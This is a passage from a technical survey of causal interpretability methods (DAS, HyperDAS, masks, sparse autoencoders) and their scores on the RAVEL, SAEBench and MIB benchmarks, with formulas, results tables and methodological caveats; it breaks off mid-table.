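HyperDAS uses less memory than multi-task DAS only when there are 13 or more attributes. Llama takes 16 GB. HyperDAS adds 52 GB regardless of the number of attributes, for a total of 68 GB. Multi-task DAS adds 4.1 GB per attribute, for a total of 110 GB with RAVEL's 23 attributes.

That comparison applies only if a researcher trains all 23 rotations at the same time. Training them one after another would need only about 20 GB of memory. HyperDAS also requires about 2.4 times as much computation as multi-task DAS for one pass through the training data on a city's country. If a researcher wants to find a single attribute and has a good guess about the token, multi-task DAS needs less memory and computation.

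#### Soft selections

During training, HyperDAS can mix several source tokens and write the result into several base tokens. In the final evaluation, each selected base token must take its value from exactly one source token, and each source token can be used only once. A *sparsity loss* trains the hypernetwork towards such one-to-one pairings by penalising it for pairing a source token strongly with several base tokens.

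Sun and colleagues compared three strengths of this loss on facts about occupations. With soft selections, all three versions had a disentangle score of about 94%, but only the intermediate strength gave a usable selection. Without the loss, the hypernetwork copied the last token of the source's entity into most of the base tokens, and its performance dropped under the one-to-one rule. With the strongest loss, it blended all the hidden vectors and failed completely once the selections became discrete.

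The hypernetwork could also pass half of the test, the check that other attributes stay the same, without finding a separate subspace for the target attribute. Suppose the description specifies a city's latitude and the base prompt asks for its country. A hypernetwork with access to both can learn to swap nothing whenever the two attributes differ, which leaves the country unchanged. To prevent this, the researchers hid the part of the base prompt that names the attribute.

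Even with these restrictions, the best version's choice of sites is hard to interpret. For cities whose names have three tokens, it read from the last token of the name in at least 95% of the source prompts but often wrote to the second-to-last token in the base prompts. If the network stored the attribute in one place, reading and writing should use the same token. A version trained to treat the two inputs alike consistently chose the last token, but its average disentangle score was only 76.9%, less than one point above multi-task DAS.

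## Tests on facts about cities

When a language model processes "Paris", a single hidden vector holds the city's country, continent, language and other facts. Several studies compare masks, rotations and probes by testing whether an intervention can change the country a model assigns to a city without also changing the continent or language it assigns. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark for this test in *RAVEL*, and Sun and colleagues later evaluated HyperDAS on it. Other researchers have applied the test to GPT-2 small and used it to score SAEs, and *MIB* includes a version of it.

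The high-level causal model has one variable for each attribute of the city. The city's name sets all of these variables, and the rest of the prompt determines which one the model outputs.

### Cause, isolation and the disentangle score

Suppose the target attribute is the continent, the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping in the right features from the source should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". If the base is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as "French". The source doesn't mention continents, so the swap can work only if the model retrieves Tokyo's continent whenever it processes the name.

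The *cause score* measures how often the target attribute changes as predicted, and the *isolation score* measures how often the other attributes stay the same:

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \frac{1}{|D_A|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D_A}\mathbf{1}\{\mathcal{N}_{\Pi\leftarrow s}(b) = A_s\},$$

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\frac{1}{|D_{A^*}|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D_{A^*}}\mathbf{1}\{\mathcal{N}_{\Pi\leftarrow s}(b) = A^*_b\}.$$

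$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attributes, and $D_A$ contains the pairs whose base prompt concerns attribute $A$. $A_s$ is the value of $A$ for the source city, and $A^*_b$ is the value of another attribute for the base city. Both scores are interchange intervention accuracies (IIA), measured on different pairs. The *disentangle score* is their average.

A method that swaps nothing scores about 50%, and one that swaps everything scores at most 50% if the two cities share no values. A score near 50% is therefore no evidence that a method has separated the attributes.

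A score of 100% may be impossible for some attributes. If the network computes a city's continent from its country, changing the country should change the continent too, and a low isolation score would correctly describe the network. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose attributes that are related in different ways. For example, a city's country determines its continent, while latitude and longitude are much less related but have the same kind of answer.

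### RAVEL

RAVEL covers 3,552 cities and six attributes of each: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. It also covers Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For Llama2-7B, a 32-layer language model, Huang and colleagues kept the entities and prompts that the model handled best, including 800 cities on which it was 97% accurate.

The data has two splits. The *Entity* split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing, with the same prompt templates throughout. The *Context* split divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the same entities throughout.

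Linear probes at layer 7 predicted every city attribute with about 100% accuracy for cities in their training data. On new cities, their accuracy fell to 78% for country and 18% for latitude. A probe can memorise the latitudes of the cities it was trained on, which doesn't help it predict the latitudes of others.

#### Five families of methods

All methods intervened on the hidden vector at the last token of the entity's name. Principal component analysis and an SAE found features without attribute labels. A linear classifier then selected the features that best predicted the attribute, so neither method used a trained mask. The SAE learned its 16,384 features from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity.

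The third family was probing, for which Huang and colleagues used an adversarial probe. The probe learns to remove $k$ directions from the hidden vector so that a classifier, trained alongside it, has difficulty predicting the attribute from what remains. Huang and colleagues then used the removed directions as the features to swap.

The other two families were DBM on neurons and DAS. In their usual form, both train only on pairs where the answer should change, so nothing discourages them from changing the language along with the country. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task versions, MDBM and MDAS, which add a loss for every attribute that should stay the same:

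$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{iso}}(A^*).$$

Each term is a cross-entropy. The first uses the source's value of the target attribute as its label, and each of the others uses the base's value of one remaining attribute. With this loss, DBM generally worked better without a sparsity penalty, because swapping an unnecessary neuron could already raise the isolation loss.

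#### Scores by method

The first two score columns average over all five entity types. The last two break down the results for new cities. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Disentangle: new entities | Disentangle: new contexts | New cities: cause | New cities: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-vector baseline | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
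| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

The SAE and the adversarial probe scored about as well as swapping nothing. Swapping the SAE features selected for a city's language had little effect, changing the language in only 5% of cases and preserving the other attributes in 92%.

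MDAS had the highest score on both splits. On new cities, DAS changed the country in 84% of cases but preserved the other attributes in only 30%. MDAS changed the country in 66% and preserved the others in 83%. The extra loss terms therefore improved isolation but lowered the cause score.

MDBM selects neurons and MDAS learns a rotation, but both have the same training objective, so they give the clearest comparison between the two approaches. MDAS scored 6.4 points higher on new entities and 11.7 points higher on new contexts.

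Even MDAS could not fully separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. The same pairs were hard to separate with all five methods trained on attribute labels or interventions. This suggests the difficulty comes from how Llama2-7B represents these facts, although all five methods were applied to the same token. Language and continent were separable. Isolation of country under MDAS rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16, so the attributes seem to become more separate as the model processes the city's name.

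MDAS did especially poorly on new verbs, changing their past tense in only 1.2% of cases, compared with 17.3% for verbs in its training data. Every verb has its own past tense, so a new verb requires an answer that never appeared in training.

HyperDAS outscored MDAS overall. When Sun and colleagues trained one hypernetwork for all five types of entity instead of a separate one for each, HyperDAS did worse on cities and Nobel laureates but better on occupations.

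### Public SAEs on GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger removed one disadvantage that the SAE had in RAVEL by training a mask to select features in every set of coordinates, including those of the SAEs. They compared four public SAEs for GPT-2 small with neurons and DAS, which learned its rotation and mask together. One SAE came from OpenAI, one from Joseph Bloom and two from the safety lab Apollo Research.

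GPT-2 small reliably gives correct facts about few cities, even with five worked examples in the prompt. Chaudhary and Geiger kept the 40 cities that had single-token names and whose country and continent it got right. They paired each city with every city, including itself, which gave 1,600 interventions on the country and 1,600 on the continent. They randomly assigned 70% of these 3,200 interventions to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing.

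The table gives their results for country interventions at layer 1, in percent. The last column shows how often the model still answered correctly when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the hidden vector and no features were swapped.

| Features | Country changed | Continent kept | Disentangle score | Correct after reconstruction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 100 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 100 |
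| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 95 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 56 |
| Apollo SAE, trained on outputs | 84 | 24 | 54 | 67 |
| Apollo SAE, trained on outputs and later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 | 1 |

The neuron mask, which scored 71, may have separated country from continent very little, and the same may be true of the OpenAI SAE. Two cities can share a continent, and if 40% of the pairs did, swapping the whole hidden vector would score about 70, because it would change the country every time and keep the continent in 40% of cases.

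#### Poor reconstruction or poor features

The OpenAI SAE preserves almost all of the model's knowledge of these cities, and swapping its features changes the country as often as DAS does. It scores 21 points below DAS because the swap leaves the continent unchanged in only 51% of cases. Poor reconstruction can explain only a few points of this gap. Most of it must come from features that mix country and continent, or from a mask that didn't select the right ones.

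The Bloom SAE scores 51 points below DAS. If its features mixed the two attributes about as much as the OpenAI SAE's, about 21 of those points would come from the features and the other 30 from poor reconstruction. Results at layer 5 fit this estimate, since reconstruction there preserved 77% of the answers and the Bloom SAE's score rose to 64, close to the OpenAI SAE's 70.

The Apollo SAEs don't fit this explanation. At layer 5, their reconstructions preserved 83% and 84% of the answers, more than the Bloom SAE's, but both SAEs scored only 44. Their features seem to be the larger problem at that layer. At layer 1, one of them had a country accuracy of 86% after swaps, although its reconstruction alone preserved only 1% of the answers. These two figures are hard to reconcile, so the 1% is weak evidence about the role of reconstruction.

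#### The same cities in training and testing

A random split of the pairs puts the same cities in the training and test data. A test pair such as Paris and Tokyo may be new, but each city has already appeared in dozens of training pairs. Chaudhary and Geiger chose this split to give the SAEs the best possible chance, but it probably helps DAS more, because a rotation of 768 coordinates can easily fit these particular 40 cities.

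Chaudhary and Geiger conclude from the DAS score that separate linear subspaces hold country and continent, so an SAE whose features spanned those subspaces could do equally well. Their data support that conclusion for the 40 cities, but the researchers don't test whether the same subspaces would work for other cities.

### A score for sparse autoencoders

*SAEBench* turned the test into a score for comparing SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The score covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. For each attribute, *SAEBench* trains a multi-task mask to select features, using 7,000 examples. The answer should change in half of them and stay the same in the rest. It then tests the mask on another 3,000 examples. RAVEL has a split that holds out whole entities, but *SAEBench* doesn't describe one.

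*SAEBench* writes the SAE's reconstruction back without adding the base input's reconstruction error, because adding it often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02. Without that error term, a low score can also reflect poor reconstruction. For comparison, a rotation and mask trained together scored 0.87.

#### How reliable the score is

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated one SAE five times with different random seeds. The disentangle score was 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001, but the cause and isolation scores had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. These two scores must have moved in opposite directions, so the balance between changing the target and preserving the rest differed between runs. Chanin estimates that a difference between two SAEs is meaningful at 0.004 for the disentangle score and at 0.075 for the cause score.

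Chanin also tested two deliberately broken SAEs. Shuffling the decoder's directions lowered the score from 0.697 to 0.290, and an SAE with random weights scored 0.291. Tests that only read an SAE's features, such as sparse probing, did not detect the shuffled decoder. However, a broken decoder also ruins the reconstruction, so this drop does not show how well the score measures the separation of attributes. Researchers also cannot check the score against known features, because the test requires a real language model, whose true features are unknown. Chanin cites a study in which random features matched trained SAEs on several tests, including causal editing.

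#### Newer designs

In *SAEBench*'s comparison, Matryoshka SAEs did best at the usual levels of sparsity. These SAEs learn broad and specific features together because they are trained so that smaller parts of the dictionary can reconstruct the hidden vector on their own. The number of active features also affects the score, so a fair comparison has to hold it roughly constant. The table shows this effect for Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, and includes newer results from *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026). All the SAEs are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

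| SAE | Dictionary size | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 22 active features | 16,000 | 0.512 | 0.686 | 0.599 |
| Gemma Scope, 445 active features | 16,000 | 0.721 | 0.777 | 0.749 |
| Gemma Scope, 227 active features | 524,000 | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.756 |
| BatchTopK | 524,000 | 0.719 | 0.776 | 0.748 |
| BeFOND | 524,000 | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.827 |

*SAEBench* suggests that a very sparse SAE has to combine several concepts in one feature. For example, a feature for "French city" would hold both the country and the language, and no mask could separate them.

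A standard SAE encoder calculates each feature's value from a single projection of the hidden vector, so two overlapping features can both respond to the same evidence. BeFOND, designed by Vafaii and colleagues, instead adjusts the values repeatedly, and a feature that already accounts for part of the vector suppresses others that overlap with it. Similarly, wet grass could mean rain or a sprinkler, but a wet roof suggests rain, which makes the sprinkler less likely. BeFOND takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same amount of text, though it needed far less text than Gemma Scope.

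A larger dictionary also gives the mask more features to select from, but this probably explains little of BeFOND's lead. BeFOND already led BatchTopK when both had 16,000 features. Increasing the size to 524,000 raised BeFOND's score by 0.041 and BatchTopK's by only 0.02 to 0.03. Vafaii and colleagues did not find the advantage for Matryoshka SAEs that *SAEBench* reported. Their Matryoshka SAEs scored below BatchTopK at the largest size.

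Other changes to SAE design have had mixed results. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty that reduces two common faults: splitting one concept across several features, and leaving gaps in a general feature where a more specific one takes over. The disentangle score was about the same with and without the penalty. *AdaptiveK* (2025), which varies the number of active features with the complexity of the text, reports an isolation score of 0.65 and a cause score of 0.6, the latter roughly double that of other SAEs at similar sparsity.

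### Training on the tested attribute

DAS learns its directions from the same attribute that researchers then test it on. An SAE learns its features from general text, without labels for attributes such as country, and has to represent every other concept as well. A gap between their scores may therefore reflect the difference in supervision rather than a fault in the SAE. Chaudhary and Geiger accept this, and call DAS a "skyline", a reference for what is possible rather than a direct competitor.

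However, the SAE's score also depends on supervision, because the mask is trained on the tested attribute. *SAEBench* trains the mask on examples of what should change and what should not, much as MDAS is trained, but the mask can only select existing directions. In the original RAVEL comparison, a classifier chose the SAE's features without using any interventions. This weaker supervision may explain part of the SAE's low score there.

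Neurons are a fairer comparison for SAEs than DAS is, because neurons, like SAE features, exist before the researcher chooses an attribute. In GPT-2 small, masks over neurons and masks over SAE features used the same training objective and pairs. On country interventions at layer 1, the best SAE scored two points higher than the neurons, and the other three scored 12 to 28 points lower. The difference in supervision can explain why SAEs do worse than DAS, but not why three of them did worse than neurons.

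BeFOND's result suggests that features learned without attribute labels can score much closer to a supervised rotation than the best Gemma Scope SAE of the same size does. BeFOND scored 0.827, which is 0.043 below *SAEBench*'s reference score of 0.87, while the Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.114 below it. The reference method trained for ten passes through the data, whereas *SAEBench*'s standard procedure trains an SAE's mask for only two.

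## The MIB benchmark and its 2025 shared task

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares masks and rotations on five tasks. Testing on several tasks matters because a method that separates a city's country from its language may not do as well at finding the carry in addition or the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The benchmark has two tracks. The circuit track compares ways of finding the components and connections that produce a behaviour, and the causal variable track compares ways of choosing the features that hold a causal variable.

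### Tasks and test pairs

| Task | Causal variables | Models | Training examples | Public test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice about colours | Position of the right answer; its letter | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 110 | 50 |
| Multiple choice about science (ARC Easy) | Position of the right answer; its letter | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | 2,251 | 1,188 |
| Two-digit addition | Carry | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | 34,400 | 1,000 |
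| Facts about cities (from RAVEL) | Country; continent; language | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Indirect object identification | Position of the repeated name; the name itself | GPT-2 small | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The colour questions state the answer in the prompt, so the network only has to find the matching option and give its letter. The science questions use the same format but require knowledge. The high-level causal model is the same for both tasks because it uses a lookup table from question to position, without explaining how the network finds the right option.

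In indirect object identification, the network completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right completion is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

*MIB* fixes the source inputs that accompany each base input, so every method is tested on the same pairs. It also keeps a private test set for most tasks. To enter the leaderboard, researchers upload a trained featurizer, its inverse, the selected features and code that picks the tokens. The organisers then run the interventions on the private examples. For indirect object identification, these examples use names and objects that don't occur in the public data.

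The mix of pairs determines how well a method can score without locating anything. In the multiple-choice tasks, the source changes the position of the right answer, the letters, or both. If only the letters change, the position is the same in both inputs, so the network should keep its answer. A method that swaps nothing is therefore right for one of the three types of pair and gets an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 33% for the position variable. A method that transfers the source's whole answer also gets about 33%, because it is right only when the position alone changes.

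For the carry, half of the pairs are random, and in the other half the carry always differs between the two inputs. Swapping nothing gives the correct output on about half of the random pairs and none of the others, so its IIA is about 25%.

Muratore and Mathis (2026) measured this floor in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* by swapping random subspaces of the same size as those DAS learns. The random subspaces scored 33% for the position and 26% for the carry, close to the calculated values.

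### Five baselines

Mueller and colleagues tested the full-vector baseline, DAS, and DBM applied to neurons, principal components and public SAE features. DAS learned 16 directions each for the answer's position and the carry. For the answer's letter, the number of directions was half the dimension of the hidden vector, and for facts about cities it was an eighth. The researchers chose a large subspace for the letter because they expected the representation of a token to need more dimensions.

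Except in indirect object identification, they tried two token positions at every layer. One was the last token of the prompt, and the other was, depending on the task, the letter of the right option, the last token of the second number or the last token of the city's name. They kept the better position at each layer and reported both the average over all layers and the score at the best layer. A method can therefore get a high best-layer score by succeeding at a single site, but it must succeed through much of the network to get a high average.

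The table gives some of their results, averaged across layers, with the best layer's score in brackets. The last column gives the calculated score for swapping nothing. All figures are percentages. The multiple-choice rows are for colour questions.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | SAE features | Full vector | No swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) | 33 |
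| Answer letter, Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) | near 0 |
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) | 50 or more |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) | 25 |
| Carry, Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) | 25 |

The carry figures come from the latest version of the paper. Muratore and Mathis point out that the conference proceedings version gives different figures, and that they could reproduce only the later ones from the released code.

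DAS's advantage is clearest for the answer's position, where it leads the neuron mask by 14 points on average and by 9 at the best layer. It isolates the position in the middle layers at the letter of the right option, and then at the last token. This fits the proposed high-level causal model, in which the network finds the position before it retrieves the letter. Chang and colleagues also found that full DAS had the highest average accuracy when they reran the colour questions on Gemma-2 to test PLOT.

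The full vector reaches 77% for the position at its best layer, far above 33%. For many of the pairs, the vector at that layer must encode the position without yet determining the letter. The neuron mask reaches 84%, so selecting neurons adds only 7 points.

The SAE mask scores 65% at its best layer, which is worse than swapping the full vector. A mask over neurons can always match the full-vector swap by selecting every neuron, but an SAE mask can't, because it never swaps the information that the SAE's reconstruction loses. On the continent attribute, SAE features and neurons score about the same, so the reconstruction may lose less of the information that matters for that attribute.

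Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS consistently performs best, that a mask over neurons is a strong baseline, and that SAE features are no better than neurons. The ranking by layer average mostly supports the conclusion about DAS, but the other scores limit how generally it holds.

### Where DAS does not lead

#### The answer's letter

At their best layers, the full vector, the neuron mask and the principal-component mask score between 96% and 100% on the answer's letter for Gemma-2, and DAS scores 97%. On the science questions, DAS scores 94%, neurons 99% and the full vector 100%. The full vector always scores 100% at the final layer, because every pair for this variable expects the source's answer. DAS could swap only half of the dimensions, so it couldn't exactly reproduce the effect of replacing the whole vector.

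The layer average separates the methods better, with 95% for DAS and 84% for neurons. But a high average doesn't show that the network has worked out the answer at all those layers. One of the two sites is the letter of the correct option, which the benchmark locates with the answer key. In an early layer, a swap at that site could pass the test by replacing one letter with another before the network has determined which option is correct.

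IIA also measures only whether the answer matches the prediction. If the full-vector swap already gives the predicted answer, a learned subspace that pushes the output further does not raise the score. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that an accuracy score can therefore hide an effect that exceeds what the network itself produces.

#### The carry

On Gemma-2's carry, DAS has the lowest best-layer score of the four trained methods, 35%, the same as the full vector. This doesn't mean that masks located the carry, because Mueller and colleagues consider all the Gemma-2 results to be at chance, and none of the layer averages is more than 8 points above the floor. The best-layer scores of 43% and 44% are the highest among many sites, and picking the highest score favours lucky results.

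Llama-3.1 shows what they call faint signs of success. They suggest the two models differ because Llama-3.1 reads a number such as 42 as one token, whereas Gemma-2 reads each digit separately. Gemma-2 also gets only 65% of additions right, compared with 96% for Llama-3.1, although the benchmark drops the pairs that Gemma-2 gets wrong.

The scores may be low because neither model computes a carry, or because the carry is there in a form that no rotation or mask can isolate, such as one in which its direction depends on other quantities. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations, because it assumes that the high-level causal model is right and then looks for its variables. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variables may not exist in the models in exactly the form proposed.

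#### Indirect object identification

For this task, *MIB* replaces accuracy with a prediction about the difference between the scores (logits) that GPT-2 small gives the two names. The researchers swap the outputs of four attention heads that an earlier study had linked to the repeated name. They fit the formula

$$0.048 + 2.005\,P + 0.768\,T,$$

where $P$ and $T$ are normally 1. $P$ becomes −1 if the intervention reverses the repeated name's position, and $T$ becomes −1 if it reverses the name itself. A method scores well if its swaps produce the predicted differences, so a lower squared error is better.

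| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.24 | 2.45 |
| Name | 2.08 | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.82 |

DAS comes first, but it beats neurons on the position by only 0.02. Even its predictions are typically off by nearly as much as the whole effect of the name. Its mean squared error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical error of 1.44, while reversing the name should change the difference by 2 × 0.768 = 1.54.

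#### Small differences

Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The colour task has few test questions. In Muratore and Mathis's evaluation, each pair accounted for 0.8 points, which implies about 125 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points for a score of 84%. On the task of locating a city's country, DAS scores 67% and the neuron mask 65% at the best layer for Gemma-2. With 1,000 test examples, each of those scores has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The published baselines also come from single training runs.

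### Supervision, tuning and data

DAS is the only baseline that learns its features from the high-level causal model, so Mueller and colleagues are not surprised that it does best. Like Chaudhary and Geiger, they treat DAS as a reference point for features learned without supervision.

They also didn't search exhaustively for good training settings, and used one learning rate for every task except indirect object identification. Training was short, with roughly 40 updates on the colour questions (eight passes through about 300 pairs in batches of 64) and fewer than 120 on addition (one pass through about 30,000 pairs in batches of 256).

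The colour task has only about 100 training examples, which probably hurts principal components most. One hundred hidden vectors vary along at most 99 directions, while Gemma-2's vectors have 2,304 dimensions. The science questions are a useful check because they have the same causal variables and about twenty times as many examples. For the letter in Gemma-2, the principal-component mask's layer average rises from 57% on the colour questions to 78% on the science questions, while the neuron mask's falls from 84% to 82%. For the position, the principal-component mask's average rises from 52% to 64%, and the neuron mask's stays at 63%.

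More data doesn't help SAE features in the same way. On the science questions, their average for the position is 54%, still 9 points below neurons. The SAEs learned their features from large amounts of general text, so the shortage of task examples affects only the mask.

Muratore and Mathis measured the effect of the small dataset more directly. They trained 16-dimensional subspaces for the answer's position at layer 17 of Gemma-2, using the network's own answers as targets. When they drew both base and source inputs from the 108 questions that serve as base inputs in *MIB*'s training pairs, IIA was 84.2%. With all 383 available questions, it rose to 90.8%.

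The exact pairing mattered much less. Shuffling *MIB*'s source questions among its base questions changed IIA by only 0.07 points. With the correct predicted answers as targets, shuffling lowered it by 1.3 points. *MIB*'s carefully constructed pairs therefore seem to help on this task mainly by supplying varied source inputs.

### The 2025 shared task

In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, invited researchers to submit methods to *MIB*. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Three teams entered the circuit track. Only one, led by Lea Hirlimann, entered the causal variable track. It submitted two extensions of DAS.

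DAS learns a linear map, which can rotate the hidden vector but can't bend the space it lies in. The first extension adds a small neural network to the stage that mixes the features during training:

$$\hat{x} = \tanh\big(W_d\,\mathrm{GeLU}(W_u x)\big).$$

$W_u$ expands the input $x$ into a longer vector, and $W_d$ shortens it again. GeLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and tanh maps every number to between −1 and 1. These steps let one feature's value depend on combinations of others. The "orthogonal" version is simpler because it applies tanh to the features without the two extra matrices.

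| Variable and model | DAS | Orthogonal version | Neural-network version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Answer letter, Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
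| Answer position, Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| Answer letter, Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |

The largest gains are on facts about cities, where both extensions raise the layer average by 8 to 12 points. The gains on multiple choice are 4 points or less. The team submitted nothing for Gemma-2, the science questions or indirect object identification, so the results don't show whether the improvement extends to them.

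#### What the gains could mean

Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear featurizer may learn the causal variable itself instead of finding it in the network. Suppose a hidden vector identifies the city as Paris but doesn't yet represent its continent. A flexible enough featurizer could learn that Paris is in Europe and create its own "continent" feature. Swapping this feature could then produce the predicted answers even though the network never computed the continent at that site. The organisers compare this with a probe that memorises its labels, and ask for further checks that the features hold variables the network uses.

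If flexibility alone produced the gains, the neural-network version should clearly outscore the simpler one, but the two are almost equal on cities. A featurizer able to build any variable should also improve on DAS for the carry, and the orthogonal version does not. This is only weak evidence against the organisers' concern, because the more flexible version has no score for the carry.

Arad and colleagues say that the first extension uses its neural network only during training, so its higher score may have another explanation. If the final intervention uses only the rotation, the tested featurizer is linear, and the higher score would mean that ordinary DAS training missed a better subspace. The published DAS scores used in the comparison came from short training with little tuning. A fair test would give DAS the same data, number of updates and tuning as its extensions.

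### Results from 2026

The leaderboard stayed open after the shared task, but as of November 2026, Muratore and Mathis found no entry for addition, the task with the most room for improvement. Two papers from 2026 report their own *MIB* scores.

#### Targets from the network's own answers

Muratore and Mathis learn a linear subspace and swap it as DAS does, but they take the training targets from the network's own outputs. The researcher lists the possible answers in a fixed order, such as the four letters of a multiple-choice question. If the network gives most of its probability to the third letter on the source question, training adjusts the subspace so that the swap moves the network towards the third letter of the base question. The training targets therefore require no correct answers, although the main benchmark runs still drop questions that the network gets wrong.

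With the same subspace sizes as the published DAS baseline, their method scored 76 (92) on the answer's position in colour questions for Gemma-2, against 77 (93) for DAS. On the science questions for Llama-3.1, it scored 80 (92), against 74 (84) for DAS. It scored lower than DAS on facts about cities, which the researchers attribute to the network spreading its probability over many possible answers.

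Their runs used more data and updates than the published baselines. When they gave both methods the same data and training budget on the colour questions, the two performed about equally. The published DAS scores may therefore understate what a linear subspace can achieve, at least on multiple choice.

Another experiment tested whether the subspace for the answer's position, trained with capital letters as labels, still worked without retraining when the labels in the base or source question changed. With lowercase letters in both questions, every learned subspace worked in 100% of cases. Copying the position from a question with numbered options to one with the original letters worked in 92 to 96% of cases. The opposite direction worked in only 45 to 49%, although the network answered 95% of numbered questions correctly. DAS showed the same pattern. The subspace therefore holds the position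 in a form that doesn't depend on the source's labels, but the network must also use something else to answer numbered questions.

*MIB* leaves out questions that the network answers incorrectly. In a further experiment, Muratore and Mathis trained on all the science questions, including the roughly 20% that Gemma-2 gets wrong. They then copied the position from source questions that the network had answered incorrectly. The base run followed the network's wrong choice in 86% of cases if training had used the network's own probabilities, and in 72% if it had used the correct answers. On *MIB*'s usual score, training on the correct answers was slightly better (71.5% against 70.0%). The subspace with the best benchmark score may therefore be a slightly worse description of what the network does when it makes a mistake.

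#### Local features

Shafran and colleagues applied a mask to their dictionary of local regions and tested it on four variables in each of two models. On Gemma-2, the method scored higher than DAS for the continent (85.7% vs. 84.2%) but lower for the answer's position (80.2% vs. 92.0%). They measured their own scores on the validation data and took the others from the benchmark paper, so the 1.5-point lead on the continent isn't reliable.

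They then let the mask select only the centres of the regions, not the directions of variation within them. The scores for continent, language and country hardly changed, but the score for the answer's position fell from 80% to 39%, near the 33% expected from swapping nothing. A city's continent thus seems to depend on which region the hidden vector is in, whereas the answer's position depends on smaller differences within a region. This helps explain why a ready-made dictionary can match a learned rotation on one variable and do much worse on another.

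## Overfitting and the expressive power of the map

In *MIB*, methods with more freedom to choose features often score higher. Rotations usually outscore masks, and the shared task's non-linear maps outscore rotations on several variables. This freedom helps when a variable is spread over many neurons. But it also makes it easier to produce the predicted outputs when the network doesn't compute the variable, because a flexible map from hidden vectors to features can memorise its training pairs or learn to compute the variable itself.

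### Memorising pairs and computing the variable

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of memorisation from the equality task, in which a small network compares two pairs of objects. The causal variable was the identity of the first object, and the featurizer was an invertible neural network instead of a rotation. When trained on 1,000 interventions, this map gave the predicted answer on more than 99% of them, but when trained on 1,280,000 it did so on at most 55%, little better than guessing. The high score on the small set therefore came from memorising individual cases.

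Testing on new pairs exposes memorisation but not a map that computes the variable itself. Suppose a hidden vector holds only the digits of two numbers, and the later layers look up the answer without ever computing a carry. A flexible map can add the ones digits and output the carry as one of its coordinates. If the researcher changes that coordinate from 1 to 0 for 17 + 25, the inverse map can return a vector very close to the one for 11 + 21. The network then answers 32, as the high-level causal model predicts. The map also works for numbers outside its training data, because it contains the rule for carrying.

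### Counting free parameters

It takes $kd$ numbers to write down $k$ directions in a $d$-dimensional space, but not all of them are free. Giving each direction length 1 and making them perpendicular fixes $k(k+1)/2$ of them. Another $k(k-1)/2$ only rotate the axes within the subspace, which doesn't affect the swap. That leaves

$$kd - k^2 = k(d-k)$$

free parameters. The table applies this to Gemma-2-2B, whose hidden vectors have 2,304 dimensions.

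| What training chooses | Free choices |
|---|---|
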